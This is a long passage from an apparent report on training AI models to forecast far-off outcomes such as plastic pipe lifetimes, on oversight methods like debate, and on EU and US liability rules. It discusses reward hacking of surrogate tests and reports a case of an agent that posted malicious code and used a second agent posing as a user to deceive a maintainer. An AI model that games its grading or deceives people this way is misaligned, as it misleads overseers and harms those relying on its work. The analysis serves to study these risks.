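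The history of plastic gas pipe illustrates how these methods could reward forecasters for hiding their beliefs. Suppose that in 1965 somebody had asked two teams of American engineers how strong a polyethylene pipe would be after 50 years, and had paid each engineer for matching the other team's median. Most of the laboratory data supported extrapolating the pipe's strength over time along a straight line. An engineer who had read Mruk's 1963 paper and believed the line would bend would have earned more by giving the straight-line forecast anyway.

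Karger and colleagues answer that large teams share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure paper, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But a person who finds it has to persuade about half the team to move the median, and persuasion can be slow. The industry took more than a decade to accept what Mruk had suggested.

The same researchers ran a trial in August 2020 that shows forecasters can agree closely without being accurate. Two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 policies against COVID-19 would save that year, and their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers took this as a sign that the method gives stable answers. But the forecasters also predicted total deaths, which could be checked later. Their combined median for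 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The policy rankings could still be right despite these errors, and later research supported parts of them, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings. It gave less support to the forecasters' top single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

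Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards also said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though usually not by much. In a simpler matching game that Lehmann describes, players who met repeatedly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people paid a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence for them is still too sparse and weak to recommend their use. That conclusion seems right for a decision about a 50-year pipe. The methods look more promising for questions where evidence about the answer already exists and somebody has to be paid to gather it.

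Agreement between teams is poor evidence of accuracy because the teams can share the same errors. Suppose each engineer's estimate of a pipe's life has an error with a standard deviation of 10 years, and half of the variance comes from sources that all the engineers share. The average of a team of 12 then has an error of about 7.4 years, but two such teams typically differ by only 2.9 years. With 1,000 engineers on each team, the difference shrinks to about four months, but the error is still 7.1 years.

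## Reward signals for AI forecasters

When a question resolves soon, organisers can wait and pay forecasters for accuracy, so they don't need to pay them to agree. Developers who train language models to forecast don't have to wait, because they can hide the outcomes of past events from the model and score its forecasts at once. This has worked well for questions that resolve within weeks. For questions that take decades, developers have to reward something other than accuracy, and a model can earn a high reward under each of the proposed substitutes without being accurate.

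### Training on events that are already over

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe training a model this way in *Future-as-Label*. They choose a date, generate a yes-or-no question about something due to happen later, and show the model only news articles published by that date. The model reasons about the question and states a probability four times, usually with different results. A second model with access to later news determines what happened. Each forecast then gets a logarithmic score, here with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Training makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

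Suppose the four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The scores are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, which average about −0.815. Subtracting the average leaves −0.79, −0.10, +0.30 and +0.59, so training strengthens the reasoning that led to 80% the most. If the event had not happened, training would have strengthened the reasoning that led to 20% the most. The score is an *outcome-based reward* because it depends only on the forecast and whether the event happens.

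A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast. If an event has a 20% chance of happening, training will favour an 80% forecast over the correct 20% one about one time in five. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much such luck matters by treating the answers to school maths problems as probabilities. If the answer was 30, the training target was 100 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise. One training run on these random targets came close to ordinary training on the correct answers, but another came closer to a run that rewarded the model only for the format of its answers.

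Luck averages out over many events, but the number needed can be large. If the true risk is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% will on average beat one who says 20% by only 0.01 on the Brier score. It takes about 140 independent events to distinguish that difference from chance.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. To measure calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and compared each group's forecasts with how often the events occurred.

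| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Training cut the model's Brier score by 27%, roughly halved its calibration error and put it ahead of a much larger model. But the starting point was poor, since always answering 50% scores 0.25. The comparison also omits a forecaster who always answers with the overall frequency of "yes". If a quarter of the questions resolved "yes", always answering 25% would score 0.188, not much worse than the trained model.

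### Questions without a list of answers

A model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck half the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The researchers generated the questions from about 248,000 news articles. More than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, so they had another model rewrite them and discarded those it could not fix. A model trained on questions that still revealed the answer got worse at forecasting.

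The choice of reward also affected how often the model guessed. The model gives an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is right. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, it receives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A model that honestly reports a confidence of *q* then receives q² on average, which is just 0.01 for a guess with a 10% chance of being right. Because it gained so little from guessing, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every right answer, which raised the average reward for that guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence, so the model still gains nothing by exaggerating it.

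OpenForecaster-8B has 8 billion parameters. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size.

### Old questions with known answers

The forecasting horizons in *Future-as-Label* range from days to several weeks. If a developer asks a model today to predict the state of a pipe in 20 years, the first reward will arrive in 2046, long after newer models have replaced it. Using questions from 2006 would not solve this problem, because their outcomes are already in a current model's training data.

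A model told to imagine that it is 2006 can still use its knowledge of later events. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasting models, cites research showing that neither giving a model a historical date nor telling it to ignore known outcomes reliably limits it to what it would have known at the time.

Even back-tests over a few months can include events the model has already read about. Developers state a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data supposedly ends, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real cutoff may be a few months later. The only firm limit is the model's release date. The Metaculus test is slightly suspect by that standard, because it uses forecasts dated from February 2025 and Qwen3 came out that April with no official cutoff. The model could have read about some of the events, though its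 poor score before training suggests that it had learned little about them. Chandak and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on events after the release.

A model that can search the web can also find information from after the forecast date, because a news site may update an article without changing its date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four defences used together: a date filter on searches, a second model that screens the results for leaks, date limits on data tools, and a block on sites that publish the answers. Some leaks can still get through because statistical agencies revise old figures. These measures also cannot remove what the model itself has already learned about 20 years of history.

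### A model trained on text from before 1931

Developers can leave that history out from the start. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English books, newspapers, patents and other texts from before 1931. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States. To test how well the model anticipated later events, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured the probability the model assigned to their wording. This probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

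Surprise, or how low a probability the model assigns to a description of an event, is a crude measure, since a description may be improbable only because it uses a word that did not exist in 1930. But a model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier could also answer ordinary forecasting questions with probabilities. A developer could reward one copy for the accuracy of its forecasts for 1931 and 1932, leave another copy without this training, and compare their forecasts for 1955. Since the 1955 outcomes are already known, this would show without a long wait whether training on short horizons improves 25-year forecasts.

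The test would need cleaner data than Levine and colleagues have so far. Their filter missed some later text, so their model contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its forecasts on those subjects would look much better than they should. They also used current Claude models to train it in conversation, which may have passed on modern habits. Even a clean model would provide only one version of history, in which a single war decided many of the outcomes. It could show whether a training method works over long horizons, but it would provide little evidence about a plastic that nobody had made in 1930.

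### Hoping that short-range skill carries over

Without such a test, the simplest substitute is to train the model on questions that resolve soon and use it on ones that resolve much later. There is a reasonable case for this, since weighing conflicting evidence and avoiding overconfidence are useful at any horizon. Turtel and colleagues' model improved on questions written by people, although it had trained only on generated ones. OpenForecaster-8B became better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and science unrelated to forecasting. Tetlock found that human specialists in nuclear proliferation kept some of their skill over 25 years.

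Transfer can fail even between types of short-term question. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on yes-or-no questions, its score on open-ended ones barely changed, from −0.009 to 0.004. Training on the same number of open-ended questions raised it to 0.086. Scores also fell month by month over the four-month test, although the model could read news up to a month before each question resolved. The trained models stayed ahead of the untrained ones throughout, which is encouraging, but the test covered only a small fraction of a 25-year horizon.

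A model can also do well on short-term questions by learning that little changes in a month. Suppose a type of pipe has a 2% chance of failing each year, but a model estimates 0.5%. For the next month, the model would forecast 0.04% when the correct probability is 0.17%. This error adds less than two millionths to its average Brier score, so training would do almost nothing to correct it. Over 25 years, the model would forecast 12% when the correct probability is 40%, which adds 0.08. Turtel and colleagues limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so their model could not have given the 0.04% forecast.

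### Choosing the highest score on a surrogate

Developers can reward a model for predicting or improving a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of the final outcome, such as the result of a six-month pipe test. The surrogates that failed in medicine misled people who were testing one drug at a time. An imperfect surrogate is much more dangerous when an AI system can search through thousands of designs.

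Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 plastics whose true lifespans average 40 years, with a standard deviation of 5 years. A surrogate test estimates each lifespan with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 years. If both are normally distributed and independent, the variance of the scores is 5² + 10² = 125, and real differences between the plastics account for 25 of that, or a fifth. The highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 76 years, which is 36 above average. Only a fifth of that lead, about 7 years, is real and the other 29 years are error, so the plastic with that score will last about 47 years.

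Searching harder still helps a little in this example because some of the lead is real. It stops helping if a few designs score highly because of a flaw in the test. Suppose one plastic in 1,000 contains an additive that makes it score 100 years, although it will last only 10.

| Designs tested | Winner's score without the flaw | Winner's true life without the flaw | Chance that a flawed design wins | Winner's average true life with the flaw |
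|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 years | 43 years | 1% | 43 years |
| 1,000 | 76 years | 47 years | 63% | 24 years |
| 10,000 | 83 years | 49 years | Over 99.9% | 10 years |

The surrogate test worked well enough when an engineer compared ten plastics, but it almost guarantees a bad choice when there are 10,000. Engineers would not know this from experience, because they would rarely have encountered the test's flaw.

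AI researchers call this kind of failure *reward hacking*. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, notes that most measures used in training are proxies, and that more capable models exploit them in more sophisticated ways. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, proposes balancing a high score on the proxy against staying close to familiar behaviour. For plastics, the system would favour designs similar to those whose actual lifespans are known, and would pass over some better materials because they are unfamiliar.

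Issues in Science and Technology recommends using several measures that constrain each other. If two tests each had a flaw that affected one plastic in 1,000, and the flaws were independent, both tests would be wrong about only one plastic in a million. But two tests may well miss the same problem. For example, a heat test and a pressure test could both miss damage from sunlight.

### Consistent and wrong

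A developer can check today whether a model's forecasts for 2050 are consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. If a model gives each of the two main US parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Another of the paper's ten checks tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both.

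Models with fewer contradictions in their forecasts tended to have better Brier scores. For some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, but for others it was weak. The test questions all resolved within a few months, so it is only a hypothesis that the relationship holds over longer horizons.

More consistent models tend to be more accurate, but making a model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate, just as tumour shrinkage can predict survival without prolonging it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they had optimised for, but not on the others, and its forecasts became no more accurate.

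A model's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. If a model assigns a plastic pipe a 0.1% chance of failing every year, its five-year and 50-year forecasts will be consistent, but the 50-year forecast will greatly understate the risk of failure if the plastic turns brittle after ten years.

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which Chandak and colleagues used to test OpenForecaster-8B. Chandak and colleagues report in their main text that training improved consistency by 44% on the trading measure and 19% on a second, statistical measure, but the full results in their appendix show improvements of 15% and 4%. The figures for the individual checks support the lower numbers. On the simplest check, whether the chances that something will and will not happen add up to 100%, the trained model was 46% worse on the trading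 measure. Training on real outcomes therefore made long-range forecasts somewhat more consistent overall, but it did not reliably teach the model this basic rule of probability.

### Five copies of one model

Reciprocal scoring, which pays people to match another team's forecasts, is even easier to apply to AI, because a developer can run as many copies of a model as it likes. However, the copies' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because their errors are not independent. By contrast, suppose five independent advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If all five agree, the chance that they are right is 0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵), or 99.9%.

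If they are replaced with five copies of a model that is also right 80% of the time, their agreement may be hardly more reliable than one copy's answer. For example, misleading training data might make every copy wrong on 15% of questions, while on the rest each copy independently errs about 6% of the time. All five would then be right on 63% of the questions and all five wrong on 15%, so when they agree, they would be right 63 / (63 + 15), or 81%, of the time.

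Repeated sampling removes random variation between a model's answers but leaves the errors that come from its training. *Future-as-Label* reports results consistent with this. Taking the median of seven forecasts from Qwen3-32B, before the paper's forecasting training, barely improved its Brier score on the Metaculus questions and slightly worsened it on the paper's own test questions, from 0.243 to 0.248. Calibration error rose on both sets.

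Models from different companies should be more independent, though perhaps not by much. Levine and colleagues point out that modern language models are closely related because they all learned from the web, either directly or from the output of other models. If developers reward these models for agreeing, they can all earn the reward by repeating the most common view in their shared sources.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with people is a better version of the same idea. Levy trained a model to match prices from the betting site Polymarket, since a price of 20 cents is a less noisy guide to a 20% chance than a single outcome. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model came closer to market prices than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5, but this measures agreement with the market, which the training also rewarded. A market on the condition of a pipe in 2076 would probably have few traders,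 and its price would reflect only their current beliefs.

### Rating the reasoning

A *process-based reward* depends on how a model reached its forecast. A reviewer can give it the same day, however far off the outcome is. For example, the reviewer can reward a model for checking that a test produced the right failure mechanism. This kind of reward can correct obvious mistakes that an outcome-based reward would leave uncorrected when the forecast happened to come true. But it also rewards bad reasoning that the reviewer mistakes for good reasoning.

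Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training on human ratings, warned about the method in November 2026. He told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that such training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a British government safety test. It posted malicious code, then used a second agent posing as a user to persuade the software's maintainer that the request was reasonable.

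The three-year warning is itself a forecast that nobody can check yet, and the example involves an agent carrying out a task, not a forecaster. But the point about grading still applies to long-range forecasts, perhaps more than to anything else. If a model writes a faulty program, someone can run it and correct the grade, but the grade for a persuasive, wrong estimate of a pipe's life may go uncorrected for decades. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

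Using another AI model as the reviewer makes grading cheaper. Turtel and colleagues object that such a reviewer only re-evaluates the information the forecaster already had, and can pass on its own biases. The model that resolves their questions, by contrast, sees later news.

Reviewers may do better if they only have to reject wrong answers. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that a heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. For questions with K possible answers, they send each question to a randomly chosen specialist, who judges one option. From the questions on which the specialist rejects that option, they estimate the AI system's accuracy as

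accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Here *q* is how often the system avoids the rejected option. With four options and a *q* of 90%, the estimated accuracy is 70%. At that accuracy, nearly four such rejections provide as much information as one known answer.

The method works only if the options that specialists reject are actually wrong. Many of the engineers who trusted the straight line for gas pipe might have confidently ruled out brittle cracking. A model rewarded for avoiding the options they rejected would have learned to rule it out too.

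### Debate and the missing observation

In an AI debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who wins. The judge does not need to understand the whole problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long computer program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the defender traces the calculation, and they narrow their disagreement to which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look up.

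Suppose two models had debated the strength rating of the plastic used at Waterloo. The first might have defended the straight line through the test results. The second might have replied that the rating did not account for how the specimens broke, and that the manufacturer's notebooks recorded an early change from ductile to brittle failure. A judge who knew nothing about plastics could have checked the notebooks and seen that the second model was right.

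A dishonest debater can hide an error by splitting a simple claim into many difficult ones. The critic may know that there is an error but be unable to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has arisen in experiments as well as in theory. In their new protocol, the critic gives a probability for each part of the argument, and the other debater has to identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, the critic wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest critic can then win on average without much more computation than a dishonest opponent.

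However, the protocol also rejects some sound arguments, because it accepts only those whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities. A 50-year prediction may well fail this condition. If it depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten hold is about 90%. If each has a 95% chance, it is about 60%. Wrongly rejecting such a claim is safer than wrongly accepting it, but a utility would still have to choose a pipe without the prediction.

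Debate also depends on at least one honest debater, as Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. Their alternative is to question a single model repeatedly from the same saved state, so that it cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. This removes the need for an honest opponent, but only for calculations whose result would hold even if a small share of the inputs were wrong. A lifetime estimate can depend on a single input. In the earlier example of an accelerated test, changing the activation energy changed the estimate from 11 years to 3.

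Most of the theory assumes that the AI's advantage over the judge is that it can compute more. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that its advantage is more likely to come from facts it has learned and people have not. They also prove that, for some problems, each wrong verdict by the judge can cause the model to make several mistakes, whatever learning method it uses. This is a serious weakness for predictions about the distant future, because nobody can correct the verdicts in time.

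Neither debater can win honestly by citing an outcome that has not happened yet. If the notebooks on the Waterloo plastic had contained only ductile failures, the critic could have shown that the data stopped at 10,000 hours and that extending the line past that point was a guess. But it could not have shown whether the line would bend at 20,000 hours, because nobody had kept that plastic under pressure for so long. The judge's best decision would have been to order a hot-water test before anyone buried the pipe.

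## Legal responsibility for predictions that fail decades later

Nobody can reward an AI system today for being right about a pipe in 2076. But a company has a reason to be careful now if it expects that a court could make it pay in 2076 for a wrong prediction. In most cases, however, the right to sue expires long before a 50-year prediction can be checked, and the company may no longer exist by then.

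### The EU's new rules on defective products

On 9 December 2026 the European Union replaces its 1985 law on defective products with a new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024). Under both laws, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Anyone who develops software commercially or sells it under their own name is a manufacturer.

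Only people can claim under the directive, not companies. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself. If a gas pipe cracks and destroys a house, the family can claim for their injuries and their home, but the gas company cannot claim for the cost of digging up the pipe. The directive does not cover purely financial losses either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, for example, leaves customers to bear any losses that its AI agent causes. To recover its money when a pipe fails early, a utility therefore needs a contract that provides for a refund.

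It is less clear whether a wrong prediction can itself be a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A supplier could argue that an AI estimate of a pipe's life is also just advice. An injured person could reply that the software is a product, and that it is defective if its estimates are dangerously wrong. Until courts settle this, it is safer to sue the maker of the pipe, because a pipe still counts as a product after it is buried.

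### Proving that the product was defective

Suppose a pipe cracks after eight years and injures a family. If the family can show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose its test results and the records of its AI model. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the pipe was defective. The court also presumes this if the pipe did not meet mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

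These rules would have helped the victims of past failures, because the evidence they needed was in company notebooks. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company still has. A supplier that lawfully deleted its records years ago can argue that it has not refused to disclose anything.

The *development risk defence* matters most for slow failures. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that, given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time, nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is what anyone could have known, not what the company knew. In a 1997 case about the old law, the Court of Justice added that the knowledge must have been accessible. By that standard, Mruk's published warning of 1963 about plastic pipe would count against a pipe maker, but Minnegasco's 1972 test report might not, because the company kept it internal.

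Software makers have less room to argue that they could not have known about a defect. This defence depends on what was discoverable while the product was under the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still send out updates has control. If a developer could learn in 2030 that its model overestimates the life of a certain plastic, it has to correct the model, but the correction will not replace pipes that customers already chose and installed using the earlier version.

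Countries can also restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines used as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Ten years, or 25

An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. But the right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, even if nobody has been hurt yet. It lasts 25 years if the person could not sue in time because of "the latency of a personal injury". The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes these as cases where medical evidence shows that symptoms are slow to emerge.

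The table applies these limits to failures that happened under other laws.

| Failure | Time from sale to harm | Limit | Could the victim still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack on rofecoxib | Under 6 years | 10 years | Yes |
| Gas explosion in San Juan | About 14 years | 10 years | No |
| Gas explosion in Waterloo | About 23 years | 10 years | No |
| Cancer at age 20 from a mother's use of DES | About 20 years | 25 years | Yes |
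| The same cancer at age 42 | About 42 years | 25 years | No |

The explosions do not qualify for the extension to 25 years because they injured people at once, even though the crack in the pipe was slow to appear. The extension therefore helps patients much more than it helps people who live above old pipes. The solar backsheets that cracked after four to seven years would have fallen within the ten-year limit. But the owners' main loss was the panels themselves, which the directive excludes, and the maker had gone bankrupt.

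The new rules apply only to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law, which has the ten-year limit without the extension. Many countries will also be late in adopting the new rules. In late summer Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the laws needed, while 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December. A directive generally does not bind private companies until a country writes it into national law, so victims in the late countries may have to use the old rules for now.

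### American statutes of repose

In the United States, a *statute of repose* bars claims after a fixed time from a sale or some other act, even if no one has been harmed yet. An ordinary time limit, by contrast, often starts only when the victim discovers the harm. Many states have no statute of repose for products, and the others set different periods.

Iowa adopted a statute of repose in 1997, three years after the explosion in Waterloo. It bars most claims 15 years after the product is first purchased, so if a 23-year-old pipe caused a similar explosion today, the deadline for most claims would have passed eight years earlier. The law makes an exception if the manufacturer expressly warranted the product for longer. This is a sensible rule for long-range predictions, because a supplier that promises 50 years in writing can face claims for 50 years. However, a supplier could avoid the exception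 by calling the 50 years an estimate and giving no warranty.

A fixed time limit can end a claim before the people harmed know they have one. The electronics company CTS sold a former factory site in North Carolina in 1987. In 2009 people living on and near the land learned that their well water contained industrial solvents, and in 2011 they sued. State law ended such claims ten years after the defendant's last act, so the deadline was 1997. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that this limit applied, which meant the claim had expired 12 years before the residents learned of the contamination. The state's legislature soon exempted groundwater contamination from the limit.

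### Records under the AI Act

A victim who can still sue needs evidence of how the company arrived at its prediction. The EU's AI Act requires such records for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, which is the company that develops or commissions the system and puts it on the market under its own name, must write technical documentation and keep it for ten years after the system's release. The system must log its operation automatically, and providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also monitor the system's performance after sale.

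The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices were delayed by 12 months to August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

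Suppose a supplier sells a high-risk system in January 2028, a customer uses it that month to choose a material, and the material fails 30 years later.

| Record or right | Minimum or maximum period | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the prediction | At least 6 months | July 2028 |
| Technical documentation | 10 years | January 2038 |
| Right to sue over the material, in most cases | 10 years | January 2038 |
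| Right to sue for a slow injury | 25 years | January 2053 |
| The failure | 30 years after the prediction | January 2058 |

Someone who falls ill in 2048 could still sue, but the company could have legally destroyed the logs in 2028 and the documentation in 2038. Monitoring also covers the AI system and not its predictions. If the provider retires the system in 2030, nobody has a duty under the AI Act to find out what happened to the materials it recommended.

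A model that predicts how long a plastic will last may not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. But the 2026 regulation narrows "safety component" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and excludes those meant only to optimise performance. A model that its supplier describes as a tool for comparing materials would probably fall outside this definition, even if people's safety depends on its predictions.

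### Why a distant lawsuit deters weakly

Suppose there were no time limits and a company knew that its product would cause a loss of 100 million euros in 30 years. At a discount rate of 5%, that loss is worth

100 / 1.05³⁰ ≈ 23 million today

Suppose the company has a 3% risk of going out of business each year, which is not unusually high. It then has only a 40% chance of still existing in 30 years, and the expected cost to it falls to about 9 million.

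Discounting alone does not make the company careless, because 23 million invested at 5% today would grow to 100 million by the time the loss occurred. The problem is the drop from 23 million to 9 million, because the victims suffer the full loss whether or not the company survives. A 15 million test programme that prevented the loss would be well worth its cost to society, but the company would save money by skipping it. With a ten-year limit on claims, the company would expect to pay nothing.

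The people who make the decision have even less to fear. A manager who approves a product at 50 will be 80 if it fails 30 years later, and will probably have received the bonus for its sales decades earlier.

### Securing the money in advance

In other industries with distant costs, companies must provide money before those costs arise. American coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring land before they mine it, usually with a bond from a third party that pays if they do not. This works as long as the guarantor can pay. Some states let large companies guarantee the cost with their own finances, which is called self-bonding. When Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they together had about $2 billion of these guarantees. Arch and Peabody replaced theirs with third-party bonds when they emerged from bankruptcy, but the states had come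 close to relying on companies that could not pay.

A separate fund avoids that risk but can still be too small. Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund is meant to pay for dismantling power stations now owned by EDF. In the two years to 2022, the government had to add about £10.7 billion because expected costs had risen and much of the money was earning little interest. A pipe supplier would face the same uncertainty. If it set aside 23 million to cover a loss of 100 million in 30 years, expecting to earn 5% a year, but earned only 3%, the fund would hold 56 million when the loss came due.

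Compulsory insurance spreads the risk and gives somebody besides the buyer a reason to question the prediction. Since 1978 French law has required builders to insure their ten-year liability for serious defects. The insurance continues to cover finished work if the builder goes out of business. Insurers may charge more for unproven materials and techniques, or refuse to cover them. Reports from claims also feed a national database of building defects, the kind of record that US investigators lacked for plastic gas pipe. But insurers can fail too. Denmark's Alpha Insurance, which had sold this cover in France, went bankrupt in 2018. Ten years of cover would also have been too short for the explosion in San Juan, let alone the one in Waterloo.

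An industry-wide fund can pay victims even when nobody can identify the manufacturer or the manufacturer has closed. The US vaccine injury programme charges 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents and compensates people without requiring proof of fault. It has paid more than $5 billion since 1988, though contested claims can take years. A flat charge does little to make individual companies more careful, because careful and careless companies pay the same. A fund for long-lived materials could charge less for products supported by stronger evidence.

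The Product Liability Directive allows, but does not require, countries to set up such schemes for victims of companies that are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without public money.

### The case against long liability

Manufacturers argue that liability without a time limit keeps useful products off the market, and they have some good evidence. American companies delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits, which could involve aircraft that had been flying for decades. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna restarted production, and industry deliveries reached about 2,800 in 2000. The law probably helped, but deliveries recovered to only about a sixth of the 1978 level, so liability was not the only cause of the decline. Expensive fuel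 and competition from used planes also hurt sales.

Vaccines are a more worrying example. In the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough temporarily left the United States with a single commercial supplier, and Congress created the compensation programme in response. Later research largely cleared the vaccine of causing the permanent brain damage that many of the suits alleged. Liability that lasts for decades would similarly delay good materials as well as bad ones.

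European politicians are having a similar argument about AI. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted to revive the directive, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. That comparison works for products that fail while their makers are still in business. Neither side's answer is enough for predictions that fail after 30 years, because the AI Act does not compensate victims and the withdrawn directive would have made fault easier to prove without extending national time limits.

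A compromise would be to cap the amount of liability instead of how long it lasts. A supplier that had to set aside a fixed sum for 50 years could include it in the price, but it cannot price an unlimited claim. The cap would have to be high enough to make better testing worthwhile, and setting it requires estimating a risk that nobody can yet measure.

### Dividing responsibility

In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system. A claim that a pipe will last 50 years involves at least four parties: the model's developer, the supplier, the engineer who signs the approval and the utility that buys the pipe. A fair division would hold each party responsible for what it could have checked or controlled.

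The supplier should bear most of the responsibility and should not be able to avoid it by blaming the AI system. The supplier chose to make the claim, profits from it, and can test the pipe. It also knows how many other plastics the model assessed before ranking this one highest.

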